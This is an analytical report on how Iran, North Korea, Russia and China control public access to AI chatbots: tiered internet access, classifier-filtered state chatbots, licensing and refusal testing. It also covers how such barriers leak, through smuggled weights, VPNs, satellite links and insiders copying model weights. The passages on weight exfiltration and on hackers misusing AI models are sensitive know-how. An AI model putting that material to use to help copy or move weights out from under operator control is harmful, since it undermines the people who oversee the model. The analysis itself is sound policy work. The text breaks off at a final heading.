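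People soon began selling privileged access. In early March, Telegram channels that sold VPNs advertised a code that MCI customers could dial to buy unfiltered internet at about 40,000 tomans per gigabyte. The code belonged to an internal MCI project for selected users. Filterwatch's sources suspected that companies involved in the filtering system, including Douran, which also sells VPNs, had helped leak it. MCI disabled the code but continued the project with new ones. Internet Pro SIMs later appeared on the black market too, and the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, ordered prosecutors to investigate. MCI belongs to a consortium with close ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects the regime. An organisation close to the security forces was therefore earning money from the shortage that the security council had created.

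### The cost, the anger and the split in the government

Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost of the blackout at $30 to 40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice that, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Over 88 days, the direct losses alone would total $2.6 to 3.5 billion. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based abroad, put the loss at about $1.8 billion over two months, or about $30 million a day, the low end of Kolahi's range for direct costs. The blackout's effects are hard to separate from those of war damage, inflation and an American blockade of Iranian ports, which hit the same businesses at the same time.

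Communications Minister Sattar Hashemi said that about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet. Far fewer are known to have lost them. Payande reports layoffs in software, marketing and finance, and cash.ch's *Irans Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* puts the number of newly unemployed in the thousands.

Filterwatch argues that the state gives access to journalists, academics and business owners because they complain most effectively, and expects them to go quiet once they have it. In 2026 this only partly worked. Iran's 300,000-strong nurses' union and several lawyers' groups rejected Internet Pro in solidarity with everyone else. A visual artist told AFP he would not pay ten times the normal price for "a little amount of freedom". The tech worker who did pay said people accused him of putting money in the government's pocket. The National (2026) reported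 that when the connection returned, the journalist Pejman Mousavi congratulated Iranians who had refused the "disgrace" of premium internet.

The government was also divided. The security council had approved Internet Pro, and Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the National Center for Cyberspace, supported it, according to analysts CNN cited. Pezeshkian's office called the restrictions unfair. Hashemi said a whitelist had "no validity", and his adviser said the ministry had nothing to do with the scheme. It is hard to tell how sincere these objections were. Pezeshkian had attended the meeting that approved the July 2025 regulation, and Filterwatch reads an op-ed that Hashemi published in April as announcing a permanent system of selective access. Civilian ministers also had little to lose by disowning an unpopular policy if the security council was going to continue it anyway.

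An unnamed official told the Fars news agency that the restrictions were temporary and meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The threat of cyberattacks was real, as hackers had shown on 28 February when they took two state news agencies offline and used a prayer-times app with more than 30 million installs to urge soldiers to surrender. But Saremifar points out that Internet Pro sold some ordinary users roughly the filtered internet that everybody had before the war, and charging for that connection would not have made it any safer for the country. He thinks the difference is that the state can identify subscribers. Someone who connects under a national ID number is easier to warn, disconnect or prosecute than someone on a borrowed VPN.

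### Since the restoration

On 26 May, Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref announced the "first step" towards restoring access, according to Dawn's *Iran vice president confirms partial internet restoration* (2026). The rights group Article 19 said in The Daily Tribune's *Iran Begins Restoring Internet Access After Months-Long Blackout* that connectivity was still as low as 39% by some estimates. On 28 May, DW reported that WhatsApp did not work even through a VPN. A week later, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found that connections were very slow and many platforms were still restricted.

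In September officials began to admit failure but changed little. Aref compared the shutdown to closing a motorway because one driver had broken the rules, but offered no alternative. A government committee voted to let state bodies publish on foreign platforms again, while the public remained blocked from them. According to The Insider's *В Иране признали бессмысленность блокировок из-за VPN*, Ali Masoudi, a Chamber of Commerce official, called this a double standard and said the decision still needed the president's approval. The same month, lawmakers received a new bill to tighten censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

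In October the two largest mobile operators raised their prices by up to 40%. Several Iranians also told DW that the authorities had disconnected their SIM cards over critical posts. Iranian banks and government offices verify people by phone number, so losing a SIM can lock its owner out of a bank account too. ABP Live's *Iran Blocks SIM Cards Of Critics, Cutting Access To Banking, Government Services* reports that some got their access back only after deleting posts or signing a pledge. Because SIMs are linked to identities, the state can use them to punish critics as well as to favour certain users, such as professors.

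On 6 November, Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026) quoted Aghamiri as saying that restrictions would continue, to keep the United States and Israel from influencing public opinion and to protect people's "psychological security". He added that the domestic network still fell short of its targets. Most Iranians can again reach part of the global internet, under heavy filtering, but the state can still cut off access and still keeps a list of people to exempt.

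### What each tier could reach among AI services

Only one account deals with AI directly. A young woman in Tehran had used the Internet Pro line issued to her mother, a university professor. She told Al Jazeera in April that ChatGPT was blocked on it but DeepSeek's chatbot was available (*Iran expands limited internet access but restrictions remain for most*). It is unclear who blocked ChatGPT. American AI companies refuse to serve Iran, so OpenAI could have rejected a request that the Iranian gateway let through. It is also unclear whether the government chose to allow DeepSeek or just hadn't blocked it.

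For everyone else, AI access has to be inferred from internet access.

| Group during the blackout | What its connection reached | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| White SIM holders | Reportedly the whole global internet | Inferred: any service that accepts users in Iran |
| Approved journalists | Several blocked social platforms | No evidence |
| Professors on Internet Pro | Varied; in some reports only scientific databases | One account: DeepSeek yes, ChatGPT no |
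| Companies with tunnels | Their own servers abroad | Inferred: foreign models, through those servers |
| Everyone else | Domestic sites and approved apps | Inferred: no foreign model without a VPN or satellite link |

If the professor's experience was typical, the gap between the tiers was larger than the gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was months behind the frontier, whereas people confined to the domestic network could not use any foreign model. The most privileged users may have gained less than expected, because a white SIM removes the Iranian filter but leaves the user with an Iranian address. That address, which exposed white SIM holders on X, would also lead an American AI company to refuse them service.

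The price of data restricted downloading AI models much more than chatting with them. A written conversation with a chatbot takes very little data, so one black-market gigabyte could last for weeks of questions. But downloading a model with 100 billion weights, compressed to 50 gigabytes, would have cost 20 to 35 million tomans at the black-market rate, about a month's average wage. An Internet Pro subscriber could have downloaded it for 2 million, though the daily limit would have spread the download over ten days. At ordinary prices after October's increase, the same download costs roughly 560,000 tomans, or 2 to 3% of a month's wage, if the site hosting the file is reachable. Anyone who downloads it now and has a machine strong enough to run it will be able to use it during the next shutdown.

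## One model for the public and another for the state

Iran lost trade, jobs and goodwill when it cut off the internet. A government can avoid much of that by leaving people online and controlling the AI model they use. It runs or licenses a domestic chatbot, blocks foreign ones and checks questions before the chatbot answers them. North Korea, Russia and China each do some of this. Iran used SIM cards to decide who got access, but a controlled chatbot mostly filters questions, so the whole population can use it without getting answers the government objects to.

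### How a controlled chatbot works

The user first logs in, usually with an account tied to a phone number or an identity document. The question then goes to a classifier, a smaller program that estimates the probability that a question is forbidden. Its developers train it on thousands of example questions that they have labeled as permitted or forbidden. The operator picks a cut-off, say 30%, and the service refuses any question above it and sends the rest to the language model. A second filter may then check the answer against a list of banned words, and the operator stores the exchange under the user's name.

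Developers can also train the language model itself to refuse. This matters if the weights are public, because the effects of that training remain when someone runs the model on a private computer without the classifier.

A classifier can let through a forbidden question or refuse a harmless one, and moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common. A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 limits both errors. Developers must test their services on one set of questions that should be refused and another that should be answered. A service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

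Suppose a service only just meets both limits and receives a million questions a day, of which one in a thousand is forbidden. It refuses 950 of the 1,000 forbidden questions and answers the other 50. It also refuses 49,950 harmless questions, which make up about 98% of its refusals. A commercial chatbot has to refuse far fewer harmless questions or it will lose its users, so its developers will be tempted to let more forbidden ones through. Named accounts and stored queries make up for this because the state can later find the people whose forbidden questions were answered, and users who know this are less likely to ask.

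### North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea exhibited its first known chatbot at the National Exhibition of IT Successes in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026. The state channel Ryongnamsan TV broadcast a report about it on 17 November. Foreign coverage, including a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), relies on 38 North's analysis of that broadcast. The chatbot is called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". An AI institute at Kim Il Sung University built it with Phurunhanul Trading Co, a Pyongyang company that also sells smartphones.

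The screen looks much like ChatGPT's, with past conversations on the left and the current one on the right. The chatbot answers in Korean or English and translates between them. Some earlier questions were legible in the footage, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT po severokorejsku*. Users had asked about the compatibility of software for making video games and which medicine to take for a headache.

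A notice at the bottom of the screen allows only questions about science and technology, forbids socio-political and "uncultured" questions, and makes the user solely responsible for the consequences of malicious use. The footage shows a classifier labelling a query a "factual knowledge question" before the AI engine received it. 38 North suggests that the same step could screen out forbidden questions, but this is an inference from the footage. Origo's *Észak-Korea is elkészítette a saját ChatGPT-jét, bizonyos kérdéseket szigorúan tilos feltenni* (2026) notes that there is no reliable information on how the system would respond to criticism of Kim Jong Un's rule.

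38 North takes the notice as a hint that the engine can answer more than it is allowed to. That seems right, because a model trained only on science would hardly need a ban on politics. Harrison Dupré (2026) suggests in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* that the state may fear an answer that contradicts an official position. Nobody can check all of a chatbot's possible answers in advance, the way an editor can check a newspaper before it is printed.

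#### Where the model came from

A banner beside the exhibit described a generative model of "our style", the usual North Korean phrase for something developed at home. 38 North thinks the developers more likely started from an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. According to Tom's Hardware, they could also have trained a model themselves, built a system that looks up answers in approved documents, or given an existing model a set of instructions.

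An open-weight base is the most plausible of these, because training a leading model from scratch takes chips, power and money that North Korea lacks. In July 2025 the specialist news site NK News doubted that the country had the technical capacity to build its own equivalent of ChatGPT, according to RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*. The exhibition opened 15 months later. A team that starts with free downloaded weights can build such a system in that time, since the remaining work is mostly the interface, the filters and some further training in Korean.

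North Korea did not disclose what hardware runs the chatbot. HRF, an American human rights foundation, describes a report that found potential advances in North Korean AI that would be useful for surveillance, even though the country apparently cannot obtain advanced chips. In 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state-funded research body, reported that North Korean researchers had used a graphics card from Nvidia's RTX 20 series, a gaming line launched in 2018. Kim Kwang Hyok, director of the university's AI institute, has acknowledged that sanctions hinder the institute's cooperation with foreign researchers. The institute sends researchers to Russia, but Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, told NK News that Russia could not supply high-performance chips because it imports its own.

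Old cards limit how good the chatbot can be, but they would not prevent the state from offering it widely. A typical RTX 20 card has 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 8 billion weights compressed to 4 gigabytes. The card has to read all the weights once for each token, and it reads about 450 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 110 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At 55 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about nine seconds, so one card could give over 9,000 answers a day. Giving each of the country's 7 million or so mobile subscribers one answer a day would take fewer than 800 such cards, or a few times that number if most people asked in the evening. So if the public cannot use Fountain of Wisdom, a shortage of chips is probably not the main reason.

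#### Who can use it

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many people can use the chatbot. 38 North guesses that it runs locally on a closed network. The state could put it on Kwangmyong, the national intranet, without connecting anyone to the outside world, or keep it in a few universities.

Wide distribution has some precedent. Kim Kwang Hyok told a pro-Pyongyang newspaper that Ryongma, a translation program covering seven languages, had been available on mobile phones since 2021. He also said that the institute wanted to build generative AI based on Korean that would bring "practical benefit to the people". Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a recent phone, the Jindallae 7, has AI features of some kind. The state seems willing to hand out narrow tools such as a translator, which carry little political risk, but a general chatbot is riskier. The institute's ambitions go well beyond translation.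 Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* reports that the website of the institute's university described a goal of using AI to replace people's intellectual labour.

A version for phones would not be private. Fortune (2025) describes a North Korean smartphone that a Seoul news organisation smuggled out of the country in late 2024. The phone replaced popular South Korean words with approved ones as the user typed, and recorded screenshots every five minutes for officials to review. Some phones also add watermarks to files so the authorities can trace who passed them on. A government with these tools doesn't need a perfect classifier, because officials can catch some of what it misses.

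North Korean state hackers use foreign commercial models that don't have Pyongyang's topic rules. For example, they have used ChatGPT to help forge identity documents (Lee, 2025, *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*) and an AI coding assistant to spread malware (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Access may be narrow even within the elite. The Korea Times (2025) found it unclear whether the university researchers who study ChatGPT could use it directly.

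A hacker with a current American model probably has a much more capable AI than a student with Fountain of Wisdom. If Fountain of Wisdom uses a recent model that fits on a consumer graphics card, its users are about a year behind the frontier and can give it tasks about an eighth as long as a frontier model can handle. An older or smaller model would leave them further behind. This comparison doesn't apply to students who have no chatbot.

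### Russia's retreat from a ban

Russia has domestic chatbots that anyone can use, and its government spent 2026 deciding how far to push foreign ones out. In March it published a draft law covering all of AI that could have led to a ban on foreign models. Lawyers, companies and even organisations linked to the government attacked it. Kuteynikov and Popovets say in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026) that the draft gave government bodies wide new powers without solving any of the industry's legal problems, and that different interest groups seemed to have written separate parts of it.

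By June a narrower bill had replaced it. Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* ("Russia has given up banning foreign neural networks", 2026) describes the final version. The newspaper's website receives money from the digital ministry, so it may have presented the retreat favourably, though its account is specific. The newspaper says businesses may choose their own technology, but the government will decide when organisations in sensitive fields must use Russian models. Foreign systems already in place in those fields may stay until 2032 if all their data remain in Russia. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September.

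The law covers "large foundation models", defined as general-purpose models with at least 1 billion weights. This threshold is low. A model that size, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up half a gigabyte and fits on a phone, while the latest version of GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, has about 700 times as many weights. The law also applies to models made available to users in Russia, so it may cover foreign developers.

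A developer can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status, which brings state support and possibly a protected market. To qualify, it must be a Russian company, generate and store its answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". As of early October, the digital ministry was still drafting the rules for that assessment with the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical security. Under the plan, developers would disclose their models' architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would question the models and try to bypass their safeguards. The values already appear in a presidential decree, and officials want to turn them into a benchmark.

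This differs from a licence because a company can skip the assessment and still sell a chatbot. But the four main developers, Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS, have strong reasons to comply. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Storage inside Russia also puts users' questions within reach of the security services.

Most of these Russian models draw on foreign ones. Yandex used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen for YandexGPT 5 Pro, and T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, but with a design modelled on DeepSeek's. The companies use Chinese chips and Western ones that they bought before export controls or that smugglers brought in later. On two Russian-language rankings, the models are well outside the top ten.

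Russia's law constrains the state's own systems more than it constrains businesses, which is the reverse of an internal monopoly. A ministry that must use a sovereign model may get a weaker one than a private firm that installs Qwen directly. The security services could be an exception, since no public source describes which models they use.

A Russian chatbot built on Qwen may keep some of the refusals that Alibaba trained into Qwen to satisfy Beijing, in addition to those its Russian developer adds for Moscow.

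### China's licences

China has the fullest version of the system. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Applicants submit their test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. The 2024 standard sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and a national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025. A company that only builds an app on a registered model follows a simpler procedure.

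The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, and they make providers responsible for what their models produce. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law requires phone numbers to be linked to a real identity, so an account registered by phone can be traced to a person. The best-known result of these rules, reported by Harrison Dupré, is that Chinese chatbots may not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

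Within these limits, the public has wide access to generative AI. The regulator had registered over 600 services by late 2025, and officials counted 515 million users in June of that year. China blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the measures let the regulator order technical action against foreign services that break its rules. Chinese users therefore lose any abilities that the latest American models have and domestic ones lack, along with any answers the filters block.

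Chinese developers also publish the weights of strong models. Z.ai released a GLM model that, according to HRF, performed almost as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cost less. The government still allows these releases, even though it cannot filter what people ask a model running on their own machines. Developers limit the political risk through further training, and the releases win foreign customers. They also let other governments build controlled chatbots cheaply. Russian companies have already built such chatbots with Qwen, and North Korea may have too.

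The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so a ministry can run a model on its own servers without registering it or running the refusal tests. In early 2025 many local governments and state firms installed DeepSeek's models this way. Anyone with the hardware could download the same weights, but officials, unlike users of the public service, could use the model without the service's filters and connect it to government records. This may matter more to a tax inspector than a slightly better model would.

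No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has a general-purpose model much stronger than the ones its companies release. But because the laboratories are on its territory, it could order a company that finishes a model months before release to share it with the security services first. Outsiders would probably not find out. The state's lead over the public is therefore between zero and a few months, since companies that held back a release for longer would lose customers to one another.

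### Shut out from abroad

Some of the exclusion comes from American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the countries they serve, and the lists leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A provider can enforce this by checking the country of the user's internet address, phone number and payment card. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic refused service to companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. It argued that such firms might have to share data with their governments, or might use its models to develop models of their own.

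American sanctions only partly require these exclusions. They forbid almost all services to North Korea. For Iran, the Treasury's General License D-2, issued in 2022 to help ordinary people communicate, permits social media, video calls, online learning, automated translation and the cloud services that support them, but does not mention chatbots. A company could ask the Treasury whether a chatbot counts, or apply for a specific licence. Russia is under no general embargo. A 2024 rule prohibits IT consulting and cloud services for certain business software there, but does not clearly cover a consumer chatbot. No sanction forbids an American company from selling chatbot subscriptions to ordinary people in China. The exclusions of Iran, Russia and China therefore rest at least partly on the companies' own judgement of legal risk, security and payment problems.

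These exclusions help a government that wants its people to use a domestic chatbot, because it doesn't have to block foreign ones that are already unavailable to them and its own developers face less competition. The restrictions are also hardest to get around for people with the fewest resources. A North Korean operative can use stolen identities, foreign bank accounts and a posting abroad, whereas a student in Tehran or Moscow has to find a VPN, a foreign phone number and someone else's card. Jung reports that North Korean hackers had been using Google's Gemini despite the exclusion.

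The companies can reasonably reply that they cannot easily distinguish a student in Moscow from an intelligence officer there, and that opening a country to everyone would give its operatives more accounts to hide among. Closing accounts also makes operatives spend time and money, which probably has some benefit. The case for blocking access is even stronger for Chinese firms suspected of copying models through distillation. It is weakest for Iranians who want a translator or a tutor, since the Treasury has already decided that online learning and machine translation are safe enough to permit.

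| Country | What the public gets | What the state gets | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | An intranet and a phone translator; perhaps Fountain of Wisdom | Foreign commercial models for some hackers and IT workers, through false accounts | Good for the hackers, from company investigations; poor for the chatbot, from one television report |
| Iran | A heavily filtered internet, with foreign models mostly through VPNs | Unfiltered connections for officials and favoured people | Good for connections; a single account for AI |
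| Russia | Domestic chatbots, mostly on Chinese foundations; businesses may use foreign models | The same models, with Russian ones perhaps compulsory in sensitive fields | Good for the law; its testing rules are unfinished; nothing on the security services |
| China | Hundreds of registered chatbots and strong open-weight models | Internal models exempt from registration, connected to state records | Good for the rules; little on officials' use; nothing on unreleased models |

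The strongest evidence covers rules that governments publish and misuse that American companies detect. Neither kind would reveal a security service running an open-weight model on its own servers, because there would be no public service to register and no foreign account for a company to close. North Korean officials could already have a better model than the one at the exhibition without leaving any trace abroad.

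## Where the barrier leaks

People whose government shuts them out of AI can try to run an open-weight model smuggled in on a drive, reach a foreign service through a VPN or satellite link, buy time on a privileged person's account, or get help from an insider who works with the state's model. Smugglers and black markets already supply films and internet access in much the same ways, but AI differs because a model needs compute every time someone uses it.

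### A model on a memory card

The weights of a useful model take up little space. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 27 billion weights, at 15 gigabytes. That fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, along with the free software that runs it. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) describes South Korean groups that smuggle USB sticks and SD cards carrying dramas and pop songs into North Korea. The model would take up about as much room as ten films.

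Someone who receives an AI model on a smuggled memory card also needs a computer with enough memory to run it. The model then works offline, so it sends no traffic that the state could inspect at the internet gateway. The state has to find the card at the border, find the file on the computer, or hear about it from an informer. But the file never improves, so the user falls further behind newer models until another card arrives.

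### A foreign service through a VPN or satellite link

A VPN requires the least hardware, since even a cheap phone can reach a frontier model through it. The user needs an internet connection that still reaches outside the country, plus an account and a means of payment that the model's provider accepts. The state can look for the traffic patterns of VPN software, or restrict everyone to a whitelist, as Iran did in 2026. Black-market data there then cost at least 50 times the ordinary price.

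A satellite terminal avoids the gateway. It costs hundreds of dollars and needs electricity, a clear view of the sky and a subscription, which someone abroad may have to pay for. One terminal could serve a whole district because text uses little bandwidth. A chat user receiving 35 tokens a second takes in about 140 bytes a second. Even if overheads multiply that by ten, a link of 100 megabits a second could carry almost 9,000 conversations at once.

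The terminal is also a radio transmitter, so patrols with the right equipment can look for it, and the state can try to jam the signal. Baek describes devices North Korea has developed to detect and track wireless signals, and newer detectors along the border to catch people who call abroad over Chinese mobile networks.

A person using a VPN or a satellite link gets only what the company sells to ordinary customers, and loses it when the connection or the account is cut off.

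### Resold accounts and insiders

An official with an account on the state's model could sell access to it, as holders of privileged SIMs did in Iran, and the buyer would get the same model as the official. But the model's operator can limit resale more easily than an internet provider can, because it counts every token. If it caps each official at a million tokens a day, no official can resell more than that. An account that sends questions at all hours, on subjects far from its owner's job, also stands out in the logs. The price would have to cover the seller's risk of losing a job or going to prison.

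An insider with access to the servers could instead copy the weights. At half a byte per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending the weights over the network is harder if the operator caps outgoing data. An office that gets 10,000 answers a day from the model, at 2 kilobytes each, needs only 20 megabytes of outgoing data a day. With a cap of ten times that amount, copying the weights would take about seven years. The cap doesn't stop a technician who can reach the disks, so the operator also has to search and watch its own staff.

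Most of the insider's neighbours could do nothing with such a file. A foreign government or a company with its own data centre could.

Insiders could also share the output of the state's model. Someone with access might ask it to write a medical handbook or a piece of software, then pass on the result, which can spread like any other text or program.

### Why a copied model is not like a copied film

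Anyone who can read a smuggled novel can use it. A film also needs a player, but players are cheap and the same one works for every film. North Koreans have watched foreign films on the NoteTel, a Chinese media player with slots for discs and USB sticks, but it has far too little memory and processing power to run a language model.

A copied model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the user's machine must use in a calculation for every token it generates. If the weights don't fit in memory, the machine has to read them from disk. Reading a 500-gigabyte file at 5 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, so a model that uses all its weights would need that long for each token. Many large models use only a few percent of their weights per token, which might cut the time to three seconds. A 500-token answer would then take 25 minutes.

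A model with free weights can therefore still be expensive to run. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone may download GLM-5.3, but few people in a closed country could obtain $1,000 worth of computing for one task.

A government that has lost control of the weights can still control the chips. Data-centre chips are expensive and go mostly to a few countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A government elsewhere can often keep track of the few buyers in its territory.

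Gaming cards are harder to restrict. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that they cost about $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, and that they are sold in shops and need no special infrastructure. Banning them would also take them away from gamers, architects and film editors. North Korean researchers obtained one despite sanctions.

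Electricity use would expose heavy users of AI more easily than light ones. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, draws up to 575 watts, so running it day and night uses up to about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, which would be conspicuous on a household meter in a poor country. A laptop that draws 50 watts for two hours uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which a meter reader wouldn't notice.

### How far small models trail the frontier

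In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be somewhat longer, because models may have been tuned to particular tests. Epoch has published no newer measurement for consumer hardware, though in May it put the lag for open-weight models of any size at four months.

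Test results from 2026 suggest that the consumer lag has stayed in that range. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the company's index of general ability, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. By then, the best closed models scored 57. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop lowers its score by another one to three points, according to Hugging Face.

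Later claims differ more on whether small models have caught up with large ones. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about AI, reports that the newer Qwen3.8-27B runs on his laptop and scores one point above GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion weights. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk on local AI, forecast that models running on a single RTX 5090 would reach the level of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. The two may disagree because an average of test scores can hide large differences in what two models can do.

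The clearest difference is in knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, which also measures how well a model avoids inventing answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A model stores facts in its weights, and 27 billion weights hold fewer facts than a trillion. Artificial Analysis says extra reasoning can't close the gap. This matters most to people without an open internet connection, who can't check whether the model made up a drug dose. Someone filling a memory card could add reference works for the model to search, such as the text of English Wikipedia, which takes up roughly 25 gigabytes when compressed.

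Small models have become much better at reasoning. Qwen3.5 27B answers 86% of the difficult graduate-level science questions in GPQA, whereas GPT-4, the frontier model of mid-2023, managed 31%, which is close to guessing. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of similar size, completed 36% of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at its low setting. A late-2026 model on a good gaming computer can translate, tutor a student, explain a contract and write short programs.

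Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how much ordinary use such models could cover. They gave about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems, to more than 20 models small enough for personal machines. For the chat prompts, another AI compared each answer with that of a larger open model, Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as a success. For 88.7% of all the questions, at least one small model succeeded, but a user can't know in advance which one will. The average success rate for a single model ranged from 49.6% at 4 billion weights to 71.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which needs a top-end laptop. Every question was a single exchange, so the result doesn't cover long projects.

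Phones are further behind. Tunguz finds that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out, but his comparison uses HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises. Phones can answer questions but can't work through a long report. Alderson, a software blogger, writes that speed falls almost to zero once the text passes about 16,000 tokens, and that heavy use drains the battery and heats the phone until it slows itself down.

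### A household laptop against 10,000 chips

An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, which its processor can read at 100 gigabytes a second, can run a model with 8 billion weights compressed to 4 gigabytes. It must read the whole file for each token, so it can produce at most 25 tokens a second, and about 12 in practice. A more expensive computer with an RTX 5090, which reads 1.8 terabytes a second, can run the 15-gigabyte Qwen3.6. By the same calculation, it can produce at most 120 tokens a second, and perhaps 60 in practice.

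The state has 10,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, enough to fill 138 racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack running a model with 1 trillion weights produces about 400,000 tokens a second. It assumes that each request contains 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. The table is based on three words for every four tokens and all the machines running day and night.

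| | Household laptop | Computer with an RTX 5090 | State cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 8 billion | 27 billion | 1 trillion |
| Size of the file | 4 GB | 15 GB | 500 GB |
| Tokens per second | 12 | 60 | 55 million |
| Words per day | 780,000 | 3.9 million | 3.6 trillion |
| Simultaneous users | 1 | 1 or 2 | Up to 1.6 million |

The cluster generates as much text as 4.6 million of the laptops, using a model with 125 times as many weights. It also uses its memory more efficiently. A rack can read all 500 gigabytes of the model in under a millisecond, and each reading produces the next token for hundreds of people, while the laptop reads its file for one person. The neighbour could serve a few friends in the same way, but the card would soon run short of memory for their conversations.

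A cluster of 10,000 current chips could easily serve the public too. Shared among 20 million people, its output would be about 180,000 words per person per day, far more than anyone could read. A government with that many chips therefore can't blame a shortage for withholding an ordinary chatbot.

Long tasks use far more computing power, because the model has to process all the documents or code it is given. Epoch estimates that requests with 128,000 tokens of input cut output by a factor of about 40, so the cluster could serve some 40,000 users at once. Epoch also estimates that Meta's employees each use around a million output tokens a day. At that rate, with inputs of 25,000 tokens, the cluster could support about 1.4 million workers. The family's laptop would need 24 hours to generate one worker's daily output, not counting the time to read the inputs.

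If 10 million families ran their laptops for two hours a day, they would together produce about 650 billion words daily, nearly a fifth of the cluster's output. But they couldn't pool their machines to run the larger model at a useful speed, because the laptops would have to exchange data over the internet for every token. Their output would be spread across many small conversations, while the state could put its whole cluster to work on one problem.

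### Phones that open only approved files

A government can go further and control what people's devices will run. Most North Korean smartphones, Baek says, are not connected even to the national intranet. Their software refuses to open foreign files that lack a North Korean digital signature, and sometimes deletes them. In a typical signature scheme, the state uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file, then attaches the code to the file. The phone checks the code with a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one.

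This stops a smuggled model from running however powerful the phone is, because neither the weights nor the program that runs them carries the signature. The phone's Trace Viewer software can also take screenshots at any time and turn on the microphone without the user's knowledge. On the smuggled phone that took a screenshot every five minutes, the user could see the folder of screenshots but could not open it, according to Nolan. At that rate, someone who got a chatbot running and used it for an hour would leave about twelve screenshots of the conversation. Most of the phones have no internet connection, so officials probably have to inspect a phone in person to see the screenshots, but the owner can't delete them or know when an inspection will come.

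North Korean authorities also use cruder methods. Defectors told Baek that in the late 2000s, officers of Bureau 109, which hunts for foreign media, would cut the power to an apartment block in the evening to trap discs in their players, then go door to door. Bringing anything into the country has also become harder. Baek cites a Human Rights Watch count of at least 6,056 guard posts along the border with China, up from 38 before the pandemic.

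People still get around some of these restrictions, and Baek describes quiet resistance that exploits loopholes in the technology. The most obvious gap is a foreign laptop, since the phone's restrictions don't apply to it, but a household that owns one has to hide it.

Other governments could copy parts of the system. Apple already checks the signature of every app on its iPhones, and a state could order manufacturers to add its own key. Extending these checks to all computers would be much harder, because programmers constantly run code they have just written, which nobody has signed. A country that locked every computer would have to give up most of its software industry or exempt its programmers, who could then run models and share them.

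### What a state can withhold for long

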